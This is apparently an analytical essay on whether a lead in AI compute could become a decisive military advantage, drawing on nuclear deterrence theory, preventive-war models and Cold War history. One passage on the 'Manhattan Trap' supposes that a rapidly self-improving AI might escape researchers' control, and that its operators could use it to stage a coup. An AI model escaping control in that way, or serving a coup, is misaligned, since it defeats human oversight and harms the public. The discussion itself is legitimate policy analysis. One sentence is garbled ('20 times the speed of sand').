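AI may be adopted faster than the comparison with electricity suggests, because AI systems, unlike electric motors, may be able to do some of the work of redesigning the workplaces that use them. Anthropic argues that when a new model gets better at autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls it can field the improvement "in weeks, not years". It reports that the Chinese armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. It also reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

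A lead in compute would then also be a lead in labor. Parrack estimates that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, nine times the compute would let the United States run about nine times as many AI workers. It could assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else.

Nine times as many AI workers won't necessarily get nine times as much done. Parrack estimates that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If the same rule applied to military engineering, nine times as many AI workers would finish a project three times as fast. They would also need factories, test ranges and raw materials. Finding bugs in a browser suits AI especially well because the work is entirely in software and the developer can send the repair to users over the internet, whereas a warship has to wait for a shipyard to repair it.

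The effect on hardware is harder to judge. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. He bases this on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 or 22 percent on sales and administration, and 31 to 51 percent on production.

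If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, these companies' costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut in total costs would also require production costs to fall by two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale argues that much of the production cost is the cost of engineering. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This argument may be true of specialised instruments that firms make in small numbers, but it is less obvious for propellant, metal and launch pads.

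### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

A contest function models only who wins, and leaves out the damage a losing nuclear power can do to the winner. Suppose a rival has 600 warheads and the leader destroys 99 percent of them in an attack. The remaining six could destroy several cities. If each warhead's fate were independent, the leader would need a 99.88 percent chance of destroying each one to have an even chance of destroying them all, and a 99.998 percent chance to be 99 percent sure of it.

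Real warheads do not survive or get destroyed independently, because many travel together. One submarine may carry as many as 200, so missing a single boat could leave a third of such an arsenal intact. If the rival had four submarines at sea and the leader had a 95 percent chance of sinking each, there would still be a 19 percent chance that at least one escaped.

In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. They explained their reasoning at length on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. They say a state could defeat a rival's second-strike capability by destroying all the rival's weapons at once, disabling the command systems that would order retaliation, or shooting down whatever the rival launched. They think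 AI will help with each, but probably not enough.

They also think nuclear weapons protect a state even against a far richer opponent. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic resources. With m at 1, the ratio formula would give them a 99.9 percent chance of winning, yet they have had little success forcing North Korea to do anything it strongly opposes. Winter-Levy says contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will take more risk. States without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally have no such protection, so an AI leader might dominate many countries and still fall short of Bostrom's definition.

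### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and designers have made them so quiet that submarines have sometimes collided without either crew detecting the other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for tiny wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow whatever these sensors found.

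Pimpale takes this possibility more seriously than Winter-Levy and Lalwani do. He describes a dense constellation of radar satellites that would watch the whole ocean in any weather, and other satellites that would use pulses of light to detect even stationary submarines at depths of up to about 200 metres. The United States plans to launch its first satellite for a radar constellation in 2028. But radar can detect a submarine's wake only in certain conditions, and the light pulses work only in clear skies. Pimpale concedes that only underwater drones could track a submarine continuously once the satellites had found it.

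Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most such drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing their location. The leader would need huge numbers of them, some in waters its rival controls. The rival could jam signals, destroy sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China generally keep their missile submarines close to home, where they can protect them. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

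AI has a better chance of finding the missile trucks that Russia and China move around on land. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software could search them for launchers. In most published models, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be with nuclear warheads, so shrinking that area greatly reduces the number of warheads needed, even if the exact position stays unknown. The defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks, driving faster or moving under cloud, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

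AI may also help a country hide its weapons from an attacker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could preserve deterrence by making military deception more effective. An attacker that had found 600 apparent warheads would still need to know how many were real and whether there were others.

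### Missile defence and command systems

With a good missile defence, the attacker would not have to destroy every enemy weapon in its strike. But if six warheads survived and the defence stopped each with 90 percent probability, there would be a 47 percent chance that at least one got through. Even 90 percent is far beyond present systems when a rival fires many missiles at once. An American system would have to track possibly hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sand destroy them within 30 minutes of launch. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

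Pimpale thinks cheap AI labour could change the economics of missile defence. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the rival can always afford to build more missiles than the defence can stop. If AI cut the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000, the defence would have the advantage. But he forecasts a tenfold cut, which would make an interceptor cost the same as a missile.

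If an interceptor cost the same as a missile, a leader with a much bigger budget might be able to buy enough of them, but cheap decoys would help the rival. If each missile released nine decoys that the defence couldn't tell from the warhead, the leader would need ten interceptors and would again be paying $10 million to stop a $1 million missile. AI might learn to tell warheads from decoys, but rivals have a strong incentive to hide or falsify the test data it would learn from. Rivals could also avoid the defence, as Russia could with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo it is developing to carry a warhead thousands of miles under water.

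An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers hacking both the most plausible and the most uncertain way AI might help to disable a rival's command systems. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, but software flaws almost certainly exist somewhere in the networks. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but thinks AI might confuse or delay it. A short delay would matter most in an attack on missiles in fixed silos, because the attacker knows where they are but the defender can launch them within minutes of a warning.

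Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

### How sure the attacker would have to be

The leader in AI couldn't rehearse a disarming strike, because a test against a rival's actual submarines or command networks might look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that the system was right and had identified every decoy, and then order the launch of hundreds or thousands of weapons.

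Strategists disagree about whether the attacker needs to be that sure of destroying everything. Most academic theorists think destroying 90 percent of an arsenal is of little use, since the remaining 10 percent would devastate the attacker. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If the second view is right, AI could give the leading country more bargaining power well before it could disarm anyone, because that country's threats to escalate would be more believable. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads and might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That would weaken one of the moral restraints on a first strike without protecting the attacker's own cities.

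Whether a lead in AI lasts long enough for any of this depends on what the leader has to build. Satellite constellations, drone fleets and interceptors take years to build, and rivals can watch the work. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and needs five years to build such a system. Seven months after construction starts, the follower has AI as good as the AI that designed the system and more than four years left to prepare countermeasures. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to rely on its industry and its greater number of AI workers, or its lead would have to grow much longer.

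Software is a greater danger when leads are short. Winter-Levy pointed out to 80,000 Hours that an improvement in how the United States processes the intelligence it already collects might be invisible to China or Russia, so they might not know to respond. Such an improvement could expose mobile launchers within months. But software can't locate a submarine if no sensor has recorded any trace of it, so the leader would still have to find the submarines by other means before it could strike safely.

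Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for a very fast takeoff, which they think could change the outlook for deterrence. The danger would be greatest if AI improved faster than rivals could adapt their forces. Even then, they expect the leading country's own government to move slowly, because it would have to test the new systems, rewrite its war plans and persuade its leaders to take the risk.

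## How rivals can respond before a lead becomes decisive

Any system that could overcome a nuclear deterrent would probably take years to build, and rivals could use those years to try to keep the lead from becoming decisive. They could attack the leader's data centres, go to war, concentrate their own computing power, or persuade other countries to withhold what the leader needs.

### Why a declining side may strike first

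In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger can't credibly promise to restrain itself later. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this can cause war if power shifts faster than the rising state can compensate the declining one.

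Suppose a leader and a follower dispute benefits worth 100. Each would have a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, but would lose 10 in the fighting even if it won. War now is therefore worth 40 to the follower, and both sides would prefer an equal split, which gives them 50 each. But suppose the leader's AI will reduce the follower's chance of winning to 10 percent within a year. War will then be worth nothing to the follower, and the leader will have no reason to honour an equal split. If the leader can hand over at most 5 during that year, the follower gets 5 by waiting and 40 by striking now.

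If the same decline takes twenty years, the follower's chance of winning falls by 2 points a year. The leader can make up for this by conceding slightly more than 2 each year, so the follower never does better by attacking. In this example, the follower does better by attacking only when its chance falls by more than 5 points in a year. A lead that grows quickly therefore gives a rival a stronger reason to attack but less time to do so.

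The follower also has to believe the danger is real. The table shows how likely the follower must think a decisive shift within the year is before striking becomes better than waiting, assuming it keeps its half of the benefits if no such shift occurs.

| Cost of war to each side | Value of striking now | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 22% |
| 20 | 30 | 44% |
| 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 45 or more | 5 or less | striking never pays |

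Nuclear weapons make war more destructive. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that AGI will end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear states. If he is right, a nuclear-armed rival would have less to fear from falling behind. But as Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same volume, leaders act on what they believe about AGI, which may be wrong. A state that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might still attack.

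Drawing on RAND research, Jack Clark (2025) suggests in *Import AI 430* that telling politicians how powerful AI may become helps them prepare for it but may also make a preventive attack more likely. The follower isn't the only state that might be tempted to attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider states that might fight to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as states that might fight to deny them to a rival.

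*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game in which American and Chinese teams compete to build AI that would transform society. In "quite a few" of them, the runner-up attacked the front-runner to stop it from finishing. This is weak evidence about how real governments would act, because it comes from the recollections of the people who ran the games, and players near the end of a game don't have to live with the aftermath of a war.

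### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping the peace through deterrence. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to monopolise superintelligence, and they expect fear of sabotage to deter states from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

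The attacks could escalate in stages. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, the corruption of models and, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat works only if each side can see what the other is building and damage it. States could improve both abilities to make the arrangement more stable.

Data centres are vulnerable to conventional weapons. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the United States and China could not destroy hundreds of AI sites on each other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to destroy them isn't credible.

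A large lead in compute would also be hard to reverse by force. To erase a 9 to 1 lead, the follower would have to destroy eight ninths of the leader's chips and lose none of its own. If the leader retaliated by destroying the same share of the follower's chips, the ratio would return to 9 to 1. Destroying half of the leader's chips would set it back by less than eight months if its stock had been tripling every year.

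Even successful attacks on data centres would leave the leader's knowledge intact. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the hardware needed, until a state could pass the old frontier without a giant data centre. They therefore expect sabotage to delay progress but not stop it permanently. They also fear that AI will make the leading projects very good at resisting cyberattacks, leaving missiles as the only threat.

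Rivals would also struggle to decide when to attack. Mazarr, of RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps and at different times in different fields. No single step would clearly justify a war, and each side would watch the other with growing suspicion. If progress were sudden, the leader might finish before rivals could attack. MAIM would work best against a project that rivals could recognise as dangerous long before it was finished, such as a single enormous data centre, and worst against fast software improvements on chips the leader already owned.

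Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first. He would prefer that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States disperse and harden its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over holding back American progress.

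Resilience would reduce the temptation to attack, but it would also protect a leader whose advantage was growing. A leader's promise of restraint might not be very reassuring to a follower that had lost its only means of enforcing that promise. Mazarr's answer depends on progress being gradual enough that no one gets close to dominance.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a government programme to build superintelligence first, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons for starting such a race are also reasons to avoid it. They accept the race's supporters' assumptions that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. Under these assumptions, a rival would see the American project as a threat to its survival and might risk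 a limited war to stop it.

Katzke and Futerman identify three ways a race could avoid a serious risk of war:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win.
- The leader might hide its progress, which would be hard because the project would need so much electricity, construction and staff.
- The rival might think its own chances of winning were good enough to make an attack unnecessary. The race would then have to be very close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

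A large spending lead makes the last of these less likely, because a follower outspent 9 to 1 has little reason to expect to win. Spying may reassure the follower, since it can keep up without fighting if it can steal the leader's work. If the leader stops the theft by moving its research to a few isolated sites, the follower loses this alternative to war, and the leader's project becomes easier to destroy in one attack.

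Winning would be dangerous too. An AI system that could overpower every military, including those with slightly weaker AI, would probably have to improve extremely fast. That would leave researchers little time to make sure they could control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have as great an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, and could use it to stage a coup.

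In a footnote, Katzke and Futerman say they think a gradually growing lead is less likely to end in a decisive advantage, because the losing states would see the outcome coming and could intervene early, and the technology would have more time to spread. This is a strong but not conclusive objection to the claim that a lasting spending lead must become decisive. In the example with the twenty-year decline, the follower could see exactly where it was heading and still never had a year in which war was worthwhile. A patient leader that made small concessions might keep growing without provoking an attack.

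Katzke and Futerman believe states can avoid the race because they face a trust dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The table shows one side's payoffs in their example.

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same, so inspections could be far from perfect.

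That result depends on racing being disastrous. At one stage of their argument against racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum value mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 3, a mutual race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. Racing is then never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival does better by racing. If the benefits of cooperation raised the value of mutual restraint to 4, holding back would be at least as good as racing only if the state thought its rival at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers. According to RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025), which summarises a study by the same institute, the United States and China could be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side races whatever it expects the other to do.

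Inspectors would also have to tell a forbidden project from ordinary AI. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, are less hopeful about AI in general. They argue that AI's civilian and military uses are so similar and intertwined that inspectors would have to examine both sides' military and economic secrets. An agreement would be easier to enforce against a leader building new data centres than against one improving its software in existing ones.

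### Concentrating compute in one project

A follower can also narrow the gap without attacking anyone. The leading country's compute is spread over many companies, so a country with less compute in total could match the leader's largest project by pooling enough of its own.

*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, which also published the *AI 2027* forecast, estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. Google alone had about 15 percent, as much as all of China, while DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. The group imagines that by 2027 China puts two thirds of its compute, or 10 percent of the world total, into one national project, and expects the largest American project to have 15 to 20 percent. Pooling would thus reduce the American advantage from 5 to 1 between countries to between 1.5 to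 1 and 2 to 1 between projects. If both sides tripled their inputs every year and nobody copied, the Chinese project would be four to eight months behind.

The gap in compute between the countries now appears wider, at 9 to 1. If each country's compute were as concentrated as the AI Futures Project assumed, the largest American project would have 2.7 to 3.6 times the compute of the largest Chinese one. China could match the American project by pooling all its compute only if that project had no more than a ninth of American compute. Yet Parrack puts the current gap between leading laboratories at about 3.5 to 1 without any national pooling, so either Chinese compute is already quite concentrated or American compute is more scattered than the AI Futures Project assumed.

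Parrack treats the possibility that China pools its compute as the first objection to the view that the United States can safely slow its frontier research. With a 9 to 1 American lead in compute, half of China's total equals less than 6 percent of America's, which a big American laboratory might match by itself. If none could, the US government might have to bring several together.

A country with less compute can still build competitive models, as RAND notes, but pooling its compute to do so leaves less for trying different approaches and for running AI across its economy. If China pooled two thirds of its compute and the largest American project used a fifth of America's, the United States would have more than 20 times as much compute left as China for everything else.

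The leader could respond by pooling its own compute too. If each country put two thirds of its compute into one project, the ratio would go back to 9 to 1. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, China found it easier to nationalise its AI companies, while the United States more often formed partnerships with private firms. The follower might therefore have an advantage for a while, but it can pool its compute only once.

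Concentrating chips takes time. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China starts in 2026 and has almost finished in 2027, so concentrating them would help little against a lead that became decisive within a few months. A slower contest would suit China much better. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforced its export controls poorly, or in the late 2030s if it enforced them well.

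### What other countries can withhold

According to the AI Futures Project, all countries outside the United States, including China, together have a quarter of the world's advanced chips. Even if they pooled them all, the United States would have three times as many. They could do more by denying the United States supplies than by combining their own chips.

The best chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can make. If these suppliers stopped serving the United States and its stock of chips stopped growing, a follower that kept tripling its own stock every year would close a 9 to 1 gap in two years. At present the suppliers provide chips to the United States and withhold the best ones from China. They would cut off the United States only if they feared American dominance more than they valued American protection,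 trade and technology.

Other countries could also withhold land, electricity and money. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that not even the United States can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. It finds that a one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. A partner could therefore save the leader a lot of money by offering power plants and sites that are ready to use, or cost it just as much by delaying permits.

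China's control over minerals gives it bargaining power. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) lists control over critical points in the supply chain as one of China's strengths, and China refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which many electronic and military products need. Cutting off exports would hurt manufacturers quickly, but they could eventually find other sources or use less. China would also lose sales and risk retaliation.

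A boycott can only deny the leader chips it has not yet bought. It could badly hurt a leader that needed ten more years of construction, but would do almost no damage to one whose AI was about to improve itself on existing chips. In Sytsma's simulations for RAND, too, denying the leader hardware worked much better when the leader's technology did not reinforce itself. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that in their games, interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it and made the world less stable.

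### What a partial lead can buy

A leader that can't dominate its rivals may still get a better deal from them. In the earlier example, a follower with an even chance of winning a war would accept any lasting settlement worth more than 40. If the leader's AI permanently reduced that chance to 40 percent, the follower would accept anything above 30, so the lead would be worth 10 to the leader without a war.

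In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), like Anthropic, want the United States to bargain from a position of strength. But they doubt that China would sign an agreement to slow AI development if it had to stay in second place permanently. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling China's progress to obtain a deal that restrains both sides.

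Such a deal would have to address the problem that Fearon and Powell described. China would give up its chance to catch up in return for promises that a stronger United States could later break. A limit on the growth of US compute would be more believable than a promise of good behaviour, because it would slow the shift in power that makes the promise doubtful. But the United States would then give up part of the lead that gave China a reason to negotiate.

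This kind of bargaining works best when both sides can measure the lead. A leader with a secret advantage would have to reveal it to win concessions, and that might convince the follower that it must attack at once.

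## The nuclear arms race: superiority that did not last

The United States lost its lead in nuclear weapons, although no other lead in military technology has looked so likely to become decisive. In 1945 it had the world's only atomic bombs and an economy about four times the size of the Soviet Union's, much of which the war had destroyed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by the end of the 1970s it had more warheads than the United States.

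### A monopoly with very few bombs

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from July 1945 to August 1949, but for most of that time it had few bombs to threaten anyone with. It had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about thirty bombers could carry them.

The American nuclear monopoly at best helped the United States keep what it already had. It did not stop Stalin from imposing communist governments on eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin in 1948. It may have discouraged him from shooting down the aircraft that supplied the city. Many American officials became convinced that it had, but nobody can know how Stalin would have acted if the United States had not had the bomb.

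When only the United States had atomic weapons, it had too few to dominate the Soviet Union, and American commanders didn't expect to win a war with them alone. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. The committee concluded that this would not defeat the Soviet Union, which had lost roughly ten times as many people in the war against Germany and won. Soviet armies could still have overrun western Europe.

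### How much the spies saved

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, had already given Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. In line with that estimate, Soviet designers tested a bomb of their own design, lighter and nearly twice as powerful, in 1951, two years after the copy.

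Spies couldn't supply the uranium the Soviet Union needed. It had mined very little before 1945, and its programme depended at first on about a hundred tons of uranium oxide that its scientists found in defeated Germany. Building the reactors and plants to make plutonium then took most of the four years between the first American and Soviet tests. A follower that steals an AI laboratory's methods but has too few chips is in much the same position. Even so, the Soviet Union had a bomb before mid-1953, the date American intelligence had thought most likely.

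### The war the leader didn't start

In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks before it gets weaker. In the nuclear arms race, the declining state was the leader, the United States. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in 1988 that American officials saw their nuclear superiority as a "wasting asset", and that the idea of attacking while it lasted was far more common among them than most people had realised. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, in a speech that the Truman administration disowned.

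The American government had already considered preventive war in private. Between February and April 1950, Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that wrote the policy paper NSC-68, as the biography *America's Cold Warrior* describes in its chapter *NSC-68*. The paper rejected preventive war partly because bombing would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and would leave its armies free to take most of Europe and Asia. It also argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It recommended rearmament instead. After the Korean War began that June, American military spending rose from about 5 percent of national output in 1950 to about 14 percent in 1953.

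The practical objection soon weakened. By March 1954 the Air Force planned to send 735 bombers against the Soviet Union at once. A naval officer who attended a briefing on the plan wrote that the country would be "a smoking, radiating ruin" within two hours. The Soviet Union had few ways to hit back at American cities, although its bombers could reach America's allies in Europe. The United States therefore came closest to a decisive strategic advantage in the early 1950s, several years after it had lost its monopoly.

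President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether the United States might have a duty to start a war at the best moment, but his administration ruled out doing so the next year. He asked a group of senior officers what the civilised world would do with a ruined, starving territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok. American restraint in this period owed a good deal to the opinions of a few people, so it is poor evidence that another government with a temporary advantage would do the same.

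### Short lags and a long climb

The Soviet Union trailed the United States on the hydrogen bomb by nine months or three years, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, but it weighed about 80 tons and no aircraft could carry it. *Arms Control* records that the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953, only nine months later. That device was small enough to drop from a plane, but it was about a twenty-fifth as powerful and worked on a simpler principle. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage design like the American one until November 1955, three years after the American test. Yet it dropped that bomb from an aircraft, six months before the United States first did so with a two-stage bomb.

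In 1957 the Soviet Union took the lead by testing the first intercontinental ballistic missile. The United States was ahead again with missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. It deployed them on land in 1970 and in submarines in 1971, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974 and 1979, according to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the arms control talks of the 1980s. These lags varied widely and showed no trend.

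The American lead in warheads was huge and lasted for decades. The table uses estimates from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, published by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. For each year, the lag is how much earlier the United States had reached the Soviet Union's warhead count.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio | Gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 74 to 1 | 364 | 5 years |
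| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 15 to 1 | 2,857 | 6 years |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 13 to 1 | 18,829 | 7 years |
| 1965 | 31,982 | 6,129 | 5 to 1 | 25,853 | 8 years |

The American figures are somewhat too high. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Federation of American Scientists, 2013) gives an official count of just under 300 for 1950 and a peak of 31,255 in 1967. But the pattern is still clear. Over fifteen years the gap grew about seventyfold and the lag lengthened by three years, while the ratio fell by more than nine tenths. An American official in 1965 could have cited the gap or the lag to argue that the lead was growing, or the ratio to argue that it was collapsing.

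After 1967 the United States had no use for a larger stockpile and let it shrink. By late 1989 it had 22,217 warheads, according to an official count quoted in *Number of Nuclear Warheads* (Tsui, 2000). The Soviet Union kept building and passed the American total in the late 1970s. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculate that all countries together have built about 125,000 warheads, about 97 percent of them American, Soviet or Russian. The Federation of American Scientists puts American production at about 66,500, which leaves roughly 55,000 for the Soviet Union and Russia, or about four fifths as many.

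The Soviet Union did so with a much smaller economy. Its output was about a third of American output in 1950, and between two fifths and a half by 1965. It made up the difference by spending a larger share of its output on its armed forces, as Hirshleifer's paradox of power would predict. The CIA estimated in the 1980s that the Soviet military took about 14 percent of national output, compared with 7 percent in the United States. The agency also calculated that the Soviet military programmes of 1983 would have cost $235 billion at American prices, while the United States spent $204 billion.

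That method makes a conscript army look expensive, because it values each Soviet soldier at American rates of pay. Still, the United States had clearly lost most or all of its lead in military spending by then. The Cold War is therefore evidence about two different leads, one in wealth and one in military spending. The United States stayed richer throughout, but this didn't guarantee that it would spend more on its military, because a frightened Soviet Union was willing to sacrifice more.

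### Why the extra warheads lost their value

The United States stopped expanding its stockpile because more warheads would have added very little. In the late 1960s, the Defense Department under Robert McNamara calculated how much damage different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do if they reached the Soviet Union.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
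|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

Using 1,600 warheads instead of 400 would have destroyed only another 1 percent of Soviet industry. Four hundred was a little over 1 percent of the warheads in the American stockpile, although many of those were much smaller than a megaton.

Extra warheads could still have been useful for destroying Soviet weapons before their launch. But that became harder as the Soviet stockpile grew, even though the United States still had more warheads. If an American attack could always destroy 95 percent of Soviet warheads, then on the figures above, none would have been left in 1950, 10 in 1955, 80 in 1960 and about 300 in 1965. Most of the surviving warheads in the early years would have lacked the range to reach America, so the danger to American cities grew later than these numbers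 suggest.

Hirshleifer's difference formula predicts the opposite, that a constant ratio between two forces becomes more decisive as both grow. With nuclear weapons, the follower only has to keep enough warheads to do unbearable damage. That number doesn't rise when the leader builds more, unless the leader also gets better at finding and destroying the follower's warheads.

Soviet planners reached a similar conclusion. A 1968 Defence Ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first, according to former officials interviewed in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. In the United States, the idea grew into the theory of the nuclear revolution, which holds that competing for superiority is pointless once both sides' arsenals are large and safe enough from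 surprise attack. Green summarises this theory in *The Revolution that Failed*, but disputes it.

### Superiority in a crisis

A superior arsenal may still help its owner prevail in a confrontation, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is not clear evidence of this. The United States had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. But the United States also had far stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean, and in return it promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. Twenty years later, six of President Kennedy's advisers, including McNamara, wrote that nuclear superiority had not been decisive.

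Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied all such crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was significantly more likely to win. His data cover 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents between 1946 and 2001, and he controlled for conventional strength, second-strike capability and how much each side had at stake. He treats the crises as contests of nerve in which both sides risk nuclear war. He reasons that the side with more warheads would suffer less in that war, so it should be willing to run more risk.

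*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013), published in the same journal issue, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to give something up. Threats from nuclear powers were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. They argue that a threat works best when the state making it could seize what it wants or carry out the threat without much harm to itself, and that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both.

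The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Kroenig counts any win in a crisis between nuclear powers, including a successful defence, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change and include many targets without nuclear weapons. Nuclear superiority could help a state resist threats even if it doesn't help it coerce others.

Kroenig's result also proved fragile. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) repeated the analysis in a draft paper, *Survivability not Superiority*. Each pair of opponents appears twice in the data, once from each side. Since one side's victory is the other's defeat, the 52 entries contain much less information than 52 separate cases would. Kroenig had tried to correct for this, but a coding error sorted the entries into 17 groups instead of 26. Fixing the error raised the chance of seeing an association that strong by luck alone from 0.3 percent to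 3.9 percent. A better correction for small samples raised it to 7.2 percent, above the 5 percent limit that political scientists usually accept.

Some of the cases are doubtful too. The data count France as a nuclear power in the Berlin crisis of 1961, when it had tested a bomb but had no arsenal, and Israel as one in the 1967 war, although American intelligence at the time did not. Higgins and his co-authors found that a secure second-strike capability predicted victory more reliably than a larger arsenal did, but they urge caution about this finding as well, because the sample is so small.

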